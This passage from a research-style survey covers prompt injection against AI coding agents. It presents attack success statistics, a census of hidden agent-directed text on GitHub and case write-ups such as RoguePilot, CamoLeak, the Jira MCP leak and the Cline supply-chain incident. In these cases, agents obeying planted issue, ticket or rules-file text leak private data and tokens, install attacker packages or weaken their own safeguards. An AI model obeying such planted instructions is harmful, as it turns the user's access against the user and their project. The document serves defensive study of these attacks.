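| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the text, 73.9% in a table |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
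| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often in Cursor than in Copilot, by more than 30 percentage points, although the project and payloads were the same. In Copilot the model often ran commands, but in 45% of runs they were only ordinary development commands. Both editors are closed products, so outsiders can't tell exactly why the results differed. The cause could be how each harness presents the rules or what instructions it adds. A model's attack success rate is therefore weak evidence about a product unless the test used that product's harness.

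AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched the commands the assistant ran, or if any part matched that wasn't ordinary preparation such as creating a folder. Because this rule is generous, two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the software in 99.1% of cases on whether an attack had occurred, but found that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. If the same share holds for the highest success rate, about 75% of the attacks attempted in that case ran to completion. The researchers ran each test once, so the results don't show how much repeated runs would vary.

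The next table gives the results for Cursor's Auto mode by ATT&CK tactic, averaged over the five projects. The payload counts add up to more than 314 because ATT&CK places some techniques under several tactics.

| Tactic | Payloads | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and Control | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collection | 20 | 77.0% |
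| Execution | 30 | 75.3% |
| Privilege Escalation | 38 | 71.5% |
| Credential Access | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defense Evasion | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 55.6% |

The high figure for Discovery makes sense because its payloads ask for information about the machine, such as its settings or running programs, which coding agents look up all the time. Exfiltration came last, but it had only nine payloads, and the number that succeeded ranged from two to seven depending on the project. Privilege Escalation also varied widely, from 17 of 38 in one project to 33 of 38 in three others. The order of the tactics is therefore less informative than the fact that each one succeeded more than half the time overall.

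In some runs, the agent also adapted its approach. Given a payload with instructions to find stored cloud credentials, Cursor's Auto mode first searched the whole disk and then, without further instruction, narrowed the search to the users' home folders. The attacker could therefore leave the model to work out how to search the victim's machine, which a writer of ordinary malware has to plan for.

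Liu and colleagues used 20 of the payloads to test what made the attacks work. The wording of the planted text mattered a great deal, with the number of successes ranging from none to 19 across five versions. The developer's request made little difference. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded with each of five requests, including one that asked for a README rewrite without mentioning the rules. The authors suggest that agents look for relevant project files on their own. Loading the files automatically would have the same effect.

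In a further test, they found that restricting the agent's access to the terminal did not remove the risk by itself.

These figures come from tests of mid-2025 products and models with approval prompts switched off. The 2026 article by Liu and colleagues repeats them and adds no new tests. Anyone who quotes the 84% should include the date and settings. Later studies have found lower rates with newer models, but they did not test attacks through rules files.

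### The task matters more than the wording

In one of those later studies, Zhu and colleagues kept the attacker's payload nearly constant and varied what the developer asked for, how they phrased it and which rules they supplied.

The researchers chose 20 popular projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java and planted an attack in a build file or a test file of each. In half the cases that file contained the harmful code, and in the other half it called a script elsewhere in the project. When the code ran, it sent a file from the test machine to a server they controlled. The payload was code and contained no instructions for the model, so this is not prompt injection in the strict sense. A developer who built the project or ran its tests by hand would also have fallen victim. The agent could at least have noticed the code and stopped.

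The four tasks were to install and run the project, run its tests and make sure they passed, fix a reported bug, and add a requested feature. To vary the phrasing, the researchers collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots posted on social media. They kept 635, sorted them into 15 styles, and chose the three that differed most from a plain request in a preliminary trial. One was chatty and vague, one was terse and incomplete, and one was vague and full of typos. A language model then rewrote each task in each style. With three sets of rules and skills, this made 1,920 runs of Codex with the model GPT-5.4, all without approval prompts. An attack counted as successful only if the server received the file.

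| What varied | Setting | Attack success rate | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Task | Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Task | Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Task | Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Wording | Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% |
| Wording | Plain request | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Wording | Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 11.9% |
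| Wording | Terse and incomplete | 20.5% | 10.6% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the developer asked for a test run as when they asked for a bug fix. Success rates for the best and worst wording differed by only six percentage points. After adjusting for the task and the rules, Zhu and colleagues could distinguish only the terse style from the plain request. The terse style had odds of a successful attack about 29% lower (95% confidence interval 2% to 49%). They had picked styles that stood out in the preliminary trial, so everyday differences in wording may matter even less.

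The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the added safety of terse requests. Either the agent explores the project more thoroughly and comes across the planted file, or it does less work and stops before reaching the harmful code. The evidence favours the second. In two runs on the same firmware project, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran tests six times after the plain request. After the terse one, it made 37 calls, ran tests twice and never reached the poisoned tests. Agents given terse requests also completed fewer tasks, 54.7% against 62.3%. If the added safety comes from unfinished work, developers gain little from writing shorter requests.

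The effect of the task has more to do with how the agent treats a file. Zhu and colleagues found that, in runs without extra rules or skills where the agent had read the planted file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of installations. The agent gave a warning in 11.3% of those test runs and 35.7% of those installations. In one project, the agent installing the software inspected the build file, found the suspicious code and warned the user. The agent running the tests read the poisoned test file but kept repairing and rerunning the tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents treat build files as something to inspect and test files as something to run.

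Adding security rules made the agent warn more often but had no clear effect on how often attacks succeeded. Warnings rose from about 10% of runs to 14.8%, while the attack success rate was 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% without any. The agent often gave its warning after the code had run.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the developer's task matters, perhaps because their payloads reached the agent in different ways. A planted rule is in the context whatever the developer asks for, while code in a test file has no effect until the agent's work leads to it. This explanation is tentative because Liu and colleagues varied the request with only 20 payloads in a single editor, and the studies used different models and kinds of attack.

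Zhu and colleagues also found large differences between harnesses. GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 22.6% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%. But one of the paper's tables lists no completed tasks in the 610 Claude Code runs behind that figure, and fewer for OpenCode than for Codex. Some of the apparent resistance may come from agents that did not get far enough to run the harmful code, or from a scoring fault.

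### Who hides text for agents on GitHub

Experiments like these begin with an attack already in place, whereas Nakibly and Babo set out to learn how often anyone plants one. They collected every public issue and pull request that people or programs opened on GitHub between June and September 2026, about 95 million in all. They added about 48 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, mainly to cover comments and earlier months. The two million READMEs formed a separate collection.

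The researchers looked for hidden text because searching for typical attack phrases had failed. In a trial on one month of data, the phrase search found 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, many of them ordinary English or security reports that quoted attacks. Of the 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, 4.9 million contained hidden text. Two language models, used in sequence, narrowed these to 13,141 items that seemed to address an AI system.

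In 7,890 of those items, all the hidden text came from the project's template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. If the researchers had not checked for this, they would have attributed the project's words to whoever filled in the form. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million. The 107 READMEs are about 54 per million repositories.

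Nakibly and Babo sorted the texts by purpose. They called a text an attack, regardless of who wrote it, if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steer what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
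| Restrict, identify or trap agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attack | 43 | 4 |
| Total | 2,281 | 107 |

Most of this text is part of ordinary work. Agents on the same project leave hidden notes to claim a task or hand it over, and people with a role in the project wrote 94% of the texts in that category. Other texts contain instructions for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese, or for contributors' agents not to fill in the part of a form that a person should complete. The rate of such text in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million between June and September. Coordination between agents accounted for most of the increase, and the attacks showed no clear trend.

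The 43 attacks made up 2% of the findings in issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million items scanned. Repository owners posted 13 of them, including 11 from one account that tried to get other people's agents to promote its projects. Nearly all the others came from accounts with no connection to the project. Those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, so they were not throwaway accounts. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets from the agent's environment.

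READMEs are different because a project's maintainers write them, and the victims are visitors. The four attacks found in READMEs were two texts, each appearing in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One was an instruction for language models to buy a digital token, added by the project's lead developer. The other was an instruction for coding agents to carry out a long download and training job without asking the user. Its author may have meant it as a convenience, but Nakibly and Babo counted it as an attack because it takes away the user's chance to object. They also scanned 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found no attacks.

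The language models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but reviewers checking by hand confirmed only 32 of them. The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items that the models had labelled as harmless steering. A study that relied on the models' labels would have reported more than twenty times as many attacks.

### What is possible and what people do

AIShellJack measured how often an attack works once a poisoned rules file is in place. The GitHub study measured how often people plant hidden text in issues and READMEs. Together, the two results don't give the average developer's risk, because Nakibly and Babo left out rules files, code, commit messages and all visible text. Their figures are lower limits on how common prompt injection is across GitHub, and they don't cover poisoned rules files, which had the highest success rates in tests.

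The closest evidence concerns skills, which developers also download for an agent to follow. Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from public registries. Some of these problems may not be attacks, and the scan doesn't show how many people installed the affected skills. But the figure is so much higher than the one for READMEs that shared collections of instructions deserve more suspicion than the README of a well-known project.

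Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the 43 real attacks from issues and pull requests could work. They gave each one to five recent models with imitation tools, which recorded what the model requested but ran nothing. Four of the models never followed the attacker's instruction. The smallest and fastest, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, followed it in eight of the 43 cases (19%), but in none once the researchers removed the HTML comments. Small, fast models are a natural choice for agents that check every new issue, so this model's failures may matter more than the average across all five suggests.

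Those rates are far below AIShellJack's 41% to 84%, but newer models are only one possible reason. The attackers' texts varied in quality, while Liu and colleagues had prepared theirs carefully. The attacks came in issues and pull requests, which a model has more reason to distrust than a rules file. Each model gave only one response, so an attack that needed several steps had less chance to develop. Nobody can say how much better current products would do on the rules-file test until someone repeats it with them.

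In July 2026 ATLAS still labelled indirect injection as "demonstrated". The GitHub study shows that outsiders have tried it on real projects, including those of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not that any attempt worked. Some attempts may have been security research, since six of the 43 sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack has run. The attackers rarely used repository files, which an outsider usually can't change without a maintainer's approval. They put 39 of the 43 attacks in issues, where anyone with an account can write.

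## Injection through issues, tickets and pull requests

An outsider usually needs a maintainer's approval to get text into a repository file, but only a free account to open an issue on a public project, comment on one or propose a pull request. The project's agents can read that text before any maintainer has looked at it.

A hostile README harms a project's visitors, whereas a hostile issue or pull request can harm the project itself. Nakibly and Babo point out that strangers write the text in issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' agents read it. Those agents often hold a token that can change the repository. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because an attacker can mislead it into using authority that the attacker lacks. More than half of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests targeted a project's own triage, review or build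 agent. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's setup.

Comments carry an extra risk in projects whose agents leave each other hidden notes. Anyone who can comment can imitate such a note. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check. An agent can avoid trusting an imitation by checking which account posted the note, since GitHub records the author separately from the text.

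Pull requests also weaken the protection that comes from a maintainer having to approve changes to repository files. An agent that reviews a stranger's pull request, or fetches it to try it out, reads the proposed files before a maintainer has accepted them.

In the following cases, a person asks the assistant to work on something a stranger wrote. The next section covers agents that start automatically in response to an event.

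### Asking an agent about open issues

GitHub publishes an official MCP server that lets an agent read issues and open pull requests. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works with the user's own account, so the agent can also read the user's private repositories. On 26 May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could exploit this access.

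The researchers set up an account with a small public game and several private repositories. They then opened an issue on the game, as any stranger could have done, suggesting that the project include more about its author and draw on the author's other repositories. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the project's open issues. The agent fetched the issues, read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request, which anyone could read, contained the name of a private project, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

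No software in this chain malfunctioned. The server returned the issues as it should, and the user had given the agent access to everything it read. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) therefore concludes that GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching the server. It includes no response from GitHub. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers say many users choose to allow all of them.

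Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also offers a rule, which its own software enforces, that limits each session to one repository. The company says the problem affects every agent that uses the server, whatever the model. An agent's access doesn't depend on its model, but the researchers tried one application with one model and gave no success rate, so their demonstration doesn't show how often other models would follow the instructions in the issue.

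### Opening a workspace from an issue

GitHub Codespaces provides ready-made development environments in the cloud, and a developer can open one directly from an issue. When they did, Codespaces immediately gave the issue's description to the Copilot assistant as a prompt, without the developer having to ask anything. Orca Security named this flaw RoguePilot.

The attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue and prepared a pull request for the agent to fetch. When the developer opened the workspace, Copilot followed the instructions, read the workspace's access token and created a file that made the editor send the token to an outside server. Copilot was restricted to the project folder, but this did not protect the token. SecurityWeek notes that the token gave read and write access to the repository, so the attacker could take over the project.

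The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw after Orca disclosed it. Orca says GitHub responded promptly but does not specify what it changed. The company's advice to vendors covers several steps of the attack:

- Treat the text of issues and pull requests as untrusted, and don't pass it to an agent automatically.
- Don't let the agent follow file links that lead out of the workspace.
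- Restrict the editor's automatic downloads, which carried the token out.
- Issue tokens that cover less and expire sooner.

Any of the last three could have protected the token even if the model had followed every instruction it could carry out. Cursor had already turned off the automatic download by default after the same researcher helped find a related flaw there.

### Answering a customer's ticket

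Jira is Atlassian's issue tracker, and Jira Service Management adds a portal where customers can send requests to a company's support staff. Customers cannot see the company's other tickets. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, showed how a customer could get around that limit through a member of staff. The three work for Cato Networks, a network security company. ATLAS lists their demonstration as AML.CS0039.

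The attacker submitted a ticket that contained instructions for an AI system. A support engineer then asked Claude Sonnet, which had access to Jira through Atlassian's MCP server, to help resolve it. The agent used the engineer's permissions to collect details of other tickets and posted them as a reply to the attacker's ticket, which the attacker could read on the portal. The engineer had done nothing unusual, and support systems normally send replies to customers.

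The report includes no response from Atlassian and describes the risk as a pattern that isn't specific to one vendor. It suggests blocking or flagging calls to remote MCP tools that create, add or edit something, which Cato's own product can do. Blocking those calls would have stopped the leak, but it would also have stopped the agent from drafting replies in Jira, which is one reason to connect it.

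Waizel and colleagues also outline an attack they did not carry out. An intruder who controls a business partner's email account submits a request, and an employee's agent then posts a comment with a link on every open issue. Another employee trusts the comment, which looks like a colleague's, follows the link and ends up with malware. The agent leaks nothing in this scenario.

### Asking what a pull request does

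Copilot Chat on GitHub's website answers questions about code and pull requests, with the permissions of whoever is asking. In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found that he could put instructions for Copilot Chat in a hidden comment in a pull request's description. When another user asked about the pull request, the instructions entered that user's chat. The usual notification sent to the repository's owner did not show the hidden text.

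Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that Copilot then searched the victim's private code for cloud keys and read the description of an undisclosed vulnerability in a private project. The victim's browser sent the data out by loading images as it displayed the reply. GitHub already restricted which images its pages could load, but Mayraz found a way to send data through GitHub's own image service. He rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws.

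GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August, about eight weeks before the public disclosure on 8 October. Disabling images stopped them from leaking data automatically, but it does not stop planted text from influencing Copilot's replies. Mayraz had also made Copilot recommend a malicious package and produce a link that would send private code to him if the user clicked it, and neither attack requires an image.

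The OECD incident database entry *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) attributes actual harm to the flaw. Legit Security, however, describes only a researcher's demonstration and names no victims, so CamoLeak should not count as evidence that criminals used the method.

### The four attacks in ATLAS

The table maps the attacks to ATLAS entries. The Jira row follows MITRE's case study, and the others apply MITRE's definitions.

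| Attack | How the text arrived | How the model received it | What the agent took | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | Public issue (T0093) | The user asked about issues (T0051.001) | Private repositories (T0085.001) | Public pull request (T0086) |
| RoguePilot | Public issue (T0093) | The developer opened a workspace (T0051.002) | Access token (T1552 in ATT&CK) | A new file that made the editor contact a server (T0086) |
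| Jira | Customer's ticket (T0093) | The engineer asked for help with it (T0051.001) | Other tickets (T0085.001) | Reply to the ticket (T0086) |
| CamoLeak | Pull request description (T0093) | The user asked about the pull request (T0051.001) | Private code and issues (T0085) | Images in the reply (T0077) |

RoguePilot is the hardest to classify. The token was in the workspace's secrets, not the agent's settings, so ATT&CK's Unsecured Credentials (T1552) fits better than T0083. The exfiltration partly fits both T0086 and T0077, because the agent used a tool to write the file but the editor sent the data. RoguePilot and CamoLeak also involve hidden text (T0068).

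In the Jira case study, MITRE lists the agent's use of Jira tools under Privilege Escalation. This makes sense because the ticket's author gained the engineer's access without logging in as the engineer.

PromptRiskDB gives the maturity of T0093 as "demonstrated" and lists no mitigation for it. A public issue tracker has to accept text from the public, so most of the useful defences apply later in the attack. PromptRiskDB lists three mitigations for collection through an agent's tools (T0085.001): restricting the tools' permissions, logging requests and separating the agent's components. The advice on permissions includes letting a tool inherit the user's access controls. That would not have helped in the Jira case, because the engineer was entitled to read the other tickets and the agent needed narrower access than the engineer had.

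### The lethal trifecta

Each of these agents could read private data, received text from a stranger and had a way to send data out. Simon Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". His short comment on Cato's report, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), applies the same name to the Jira attack. If any of the three is missing, planted text cannot get private data to the person who planted it, even if the model fails to recognise the attack. The GitHub MCP demonstration shows what removing each one would achieve and what drawbacks that would have.

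If the user had connected the agent with a token that covered only the public game, the model might still have followed the instructions in the issue and opened an unwanted pull request, but that pull request could have contained only public information. The narrower access would have limited the user little, since the task concerned only the game. For work on private code, they could have started another session with a different token.

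The harness would have stopped the attack earlier if it had passed on only issues written by the project's members, because the model would never have received the instructions. But the user wanted to know about the open issues, and public projects rely on bug reports from outsiders. This restriction is more practical for an agent that writes private code and doesn't need to read the public tracker.

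With read-only access to GitHub, the agent could still have read the private repositories and included the salary in its answer, but only the user would have seen it. Read-only access would also have stopped the agent from opening legitimate pull requests. It prevents leaks only if no other feature can send data out. A tool that fetches web pages can send data as part of the address it requests, and in CamoLeak the chat window sent the data just by displaying a reply. Confirming that an agent has no private data is therefore easier than confirming that it has no way to send data out.

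Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session would also have prevented this leak, because an agent that had read the public issue could not then have opened a private repository. The limit would not have stopped RoguePilot, where the stolen token belonged to the repository the developer was working on.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker may have another goal. In Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), for example, an issue assigned to Copilot caused it to add a backdoor to the project's code, which did not require any private data to leave the project.

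### When the bug report is the attack

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested whether a coding agent would do something unsafe because of instructions in an issue, whether or not any data left the machine. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the researchers turned six legitimate issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, into 696 malicious variants. These covered four kinds of unsafe action and six delivery formats: the issue itself, a comment on it, a PDF, a website, a comment in source code and the text description of an image.

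The researchers gave every variant to six combinations of product and model, with the same request from the developer each time. The agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs, or 66.5%. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface*, a post on a blog about OpenAI's Codex, breaks the result down by action:

| Action the issue called for | Attack success rate |
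|---|---|
| Install a package from the attacker | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's settings to weaken its safeguards | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that runs later | 59.8% |
| Start thousands of worker threads | 24.9% |

Developers install packages all the time, but starting 10,000 threads looks harmful no matter who asks for it. The order of the results suggests that the models' behavior depended more on how dangerous an action looked than on whether the developer wanted it.

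Singh and colleagues found that nearly all refusals came from the models, while the products around them added little protection. Vaughan's later post, *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), reports that the model explicitly refused in 82.9% of the 1,400 blocked runs and treated the source of the instruction as untrusted in the rest.

The differences between products are harder to interpret. Vaughan gives rates of 84.8% for Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% for Codex Desktop with GPT-5.4, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The later post lists two models for each product, which would make the average about 62%, well below the reported total. The rates match that total if Cursor ran with three models and Claude Code with one. In that case, the lowest rate comes from a single model, and comparing it with Codex Desktop changes both the model and the product. The finding about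 where the refusals came from is better evidence than the product ranking that the model matters.

Five of the delivery formats had the same success rate, 72.2%. This suggests that the same attacks succeeded in each, so the results look more like one test repeated than five independent tests. Moving the text, translating it or changing its appearance also made little difference. Image descriptions had a success rate of only 16.7%. In one post, Vaughan suggests that the agents distrusted the descriptions, and in the other, that software often removed or shortened them before they reached the model. If the second explanation is right, the low rate doesn't measure the models' resistance.

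Promptfoo warns against treating the 66.5% figure as the risk in real projects or using it to rank vendors. All 696 variants come from six issues in two repositories, and Promptfoo knows of no independent reproduction. The study predates several current models.

The result looks very different from the replay by Nakibly and Babo, in which real attacks from GitHub rarely worked. Newer models may explain some of the gap, but the tasks also differed. Most of the real attacks tried to divert an agent from its work, often to steal secrets, and a model can recognise such text as out of place in a bug report. In IssueTrojanBench, the developer had told the agent to deal with the issue, and the unsafe action looked like part of the solution. Tests that use only crude attempts to take over an agent will therefore overstate its safety when a stranger's bug report contains a plausible but harmful fix.

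## Agents that run automatically in build pipelines

In a build pipeline, opening an issue can be enough to start an agent, so a developer no longer chooses when the agent reads it. GitHub's service for these pipelines is GitHub Actions. A project keeps workflow files in its repository, and each file lists the events that start a job and the job's steps. The job runs on a runner, which is usually a temporary virtual machine.

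Agents are common in build pipelines. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. The search doesn't show how many of these workflows let a stranger start the agent.

### What changes when an event starts the agent

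In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker planted text and then waited for somebody to ask an agent about it. With an automatic trigger, the attacker decides when the agent runs, and can read its public reply and try again with another issue. On a public project, the attacker can also find the agent's tools, and often its prompt, in the workflow files.

In a pipeline, the issue that contains the instruction often also starts the job that runs the agent, so T0093 and the triggered form of injection (T0051.002) describe a single act by the attacker. The sub-technique is worth recording because it changes the investigation. Investigators may have no user to ask about what happened, but they can find the event that started the job in the code host's logs.

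The job may also hold secrets, such as cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). An agent needs at least the key for its model. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from a job that starts when someone proposes a change from a fork (their own copy of the repository). Maintainers can choose a trigger that provides secrets, and they have a reason to if they want automatic reviews of outside contributions. A new issue involves no fork, so this protection doesn't cover agents that sort issues.

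The job's access token determines what the agent can change on GitHub, and maintainers can set the token's permissions in the workflow file. If the token only allows reading code and writing comments, a misled agent may leak information in a comment, but it can't edit the project. The token in the Cline incident, described below, had roughly these limits, but an attacker could still have reached the project's releases by another route.

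Keeping secrets from an agent on the same runner is difficult. Anthropic's Claude Code Action could run terminal commands in a sandbox that had no access to the job's secrets. Microsoft's researchers found that its file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in the main process, which had access to the model's API key. In a laboratory test, they used text that an outsider could put in an issue to make the agent reveal the key, despite the model's safety training and GitHub's scan for leaked credentials. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it, by blocking the tool's access to sensitive system files.

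Microsoft maps this attack to T0051 without naming the triggered form, and adds LLM Jailbreak (T0054) because the model would probably have refused to print a credential.

The researchers began this work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In one, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to prepare a change that would have added a hidden script to a documentation site. If the project had merged the change, the script would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. The repository was a fork of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test what would work. The case is evidence that injection through an issue can succeed outside a laboratory, but not that anyone was harmed.

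### How an issue title could reach Cline's users

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that used Claude Code Action to read new issues, sort them and write a first reply. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the workflow put the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could use a terminal, edit files and fetch web pages.

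In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explained that an instruction in the issue title could lead the agent to install a software package. Packages can include a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code would run on the runner without the model having read it. This alone would gain the attacker little, because the job's token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code, and the only secret the attacker could reach directly was the API key for Claude.

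The attacker could then use the build cache to reach a job with more access. GitHub Actions keeps downloaded packages in this cache so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Jobs that run on a project's main branch share the cache, regardless of their tokens' permissions. The attacker's code could crowd out the legitimate entries and replace them with altered ones, which had become much easier in November 2025, when GitHub changed how it clears a full cache. Cline's nightly release job, which had the credentials for publishing Cline, would then load the altered entries and run the attacker's code.

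Those credentials were meant for nightly test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases. VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two marketplaces for editor extensions, tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for nightly test versions and ordinary releases of its command-line program.

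### What Khan tested and what an intruder did

Khan carried out only the first part of this attack. He copied Cline's repository, ran the triage workflow there with his own API key, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 installed his package in every attempt. He described the cache poisoning and credential theft but did not perform them on Cline. The AI Incident Database quotes a later update in which he stresses that he used a copy and that somebody else was responsible for what followed.

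He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, but got only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

By then, someone else had probably found a way in. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs had failed in an unusual way that matches the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool Khan had released earlier. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials.

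Cline's staff meant to delete the exposed npm token but deleted the wrong one, according to the company's own statement, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

Early on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent that also appears in ATLAS case studies. Cline published a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The intruder did not tamper with Cline's editor extensions.

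Rizwan calls the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the Cline program itself had not changed. But the damage was small because the intruder chose to install OpenClaw, and the same script could have installed malware on all of those machines.

How the intruder got the token is still uncertain. Rizwan's statement explains how the triage workflow exposed the publishing credentials but doesn't trace the theft. Khan calls the workflow the most obvious path, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed the method. The workflow was open to injection and an intruder later used a stolen token, but the connection between the two is only probable. If the intruder did begin with an issue title, the incident would meet MITRE's definition of "realized" for indirect prompt injection. Otherwise, it is a token theft at a company that makes an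 AI product.

### Where ATLAS stops and ATT&CK takes over

Khan and Rizwan give no ATLAS or ATT&CK numbers, so the table applies MITRE's definitions to the attack that Khan described.

| Step | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in its title | ATLAS: Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Khan's test on a mirror |
| The new issue starts the triage agent, which follows the instruction | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection, Triggered (T0051.002) | Khan's test on a mirror |
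| The agent calls its terminal to install a package | ATLAS: AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) | Khan's test on a mirror |
| The package's install script runs on the runner | ATT&CK: Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Khan's test on a mirror |
| The attacker's code replaces entries in the shared cache | ATT&CK: Taint Shared Content (T1080) | Khan's description, and suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs |
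| The nightly release job loads the entries and runs the code | ATT&CK: Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677) | Khan's description, and the same failures |
| The code takes the publishing credentials | ATT&CK: Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Cline confirms that an intruder had the npm token, but not how they got it |
| The attacker publishes a tampered package | ATT&CK: Compromise Software Supply Chain (T1195.002) | Cline's statement |
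| Developers install the package | ATLAS: User Execution, Malicious Package (T0011.001) | About 4,000 downloads |

ATLAS covers the attack until the agent runs a terminal command. The later steps through the install script, the cache and the release job involve no model, and an attacker who got code into the triage job some other way could have taken them too. ATLAS is useful again when developers install the tampered package, because it has a separate entry for malicious packages.

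A team using only ATLAS would have no good entry for the cache, which connected a job with few permissions to one with publishing credentials.

To fix the problem, Cline removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so attackers can no longer steal one.

### Comment and Control, GitLost and Novee's findings

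Three disclosures after the Cline incident concern agents and workflows supplied by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub. They make it less convincing to blame that incident on careless configuration, although the Cline maintainers had given their agent a wide range of tools.

| Disclosure and product | Access the attacker needs | Effect | Severity | Fix or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control: Claude Code Security Review | Open a pull request | API key and job token appear in a comment | CVSS 9.4 | Anthropic blocked one command and changed the documentation |
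| Comment and Control: Gemini CLI Action | Open an issue and comment on it | API key appears in a public comment | – | Google accepted the report and paid a reward |
| Comment and Control: GitHub Copilot Agent | Open an issue that someone assigns to Copilot | Four credentials appear in a pull request | – | GitHub called it a known limitation and was considering further restrictions |
| GitLost: GitHub Agentic Workflows | Open an issue in a public repository | Private repository text appears in a public comment | "Critical", in Noma's own words | Removing the agent's access to private repositories would prevent the leak |
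| Novee: Claude Code | Open an issue | Code runs on the runner, and credentials can leak | – | Version 2.1.163 fixes the leak |
| Novee: Gemini CLI | Open an issue | Code runs on the runner, and credentials can leak | CVSS 10.0 | Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and its GitHub Action 0.1.22 |
| Novee: Codex | Open an issue | The attacker controls the next agent run | – | OpenAI released a mitigation |

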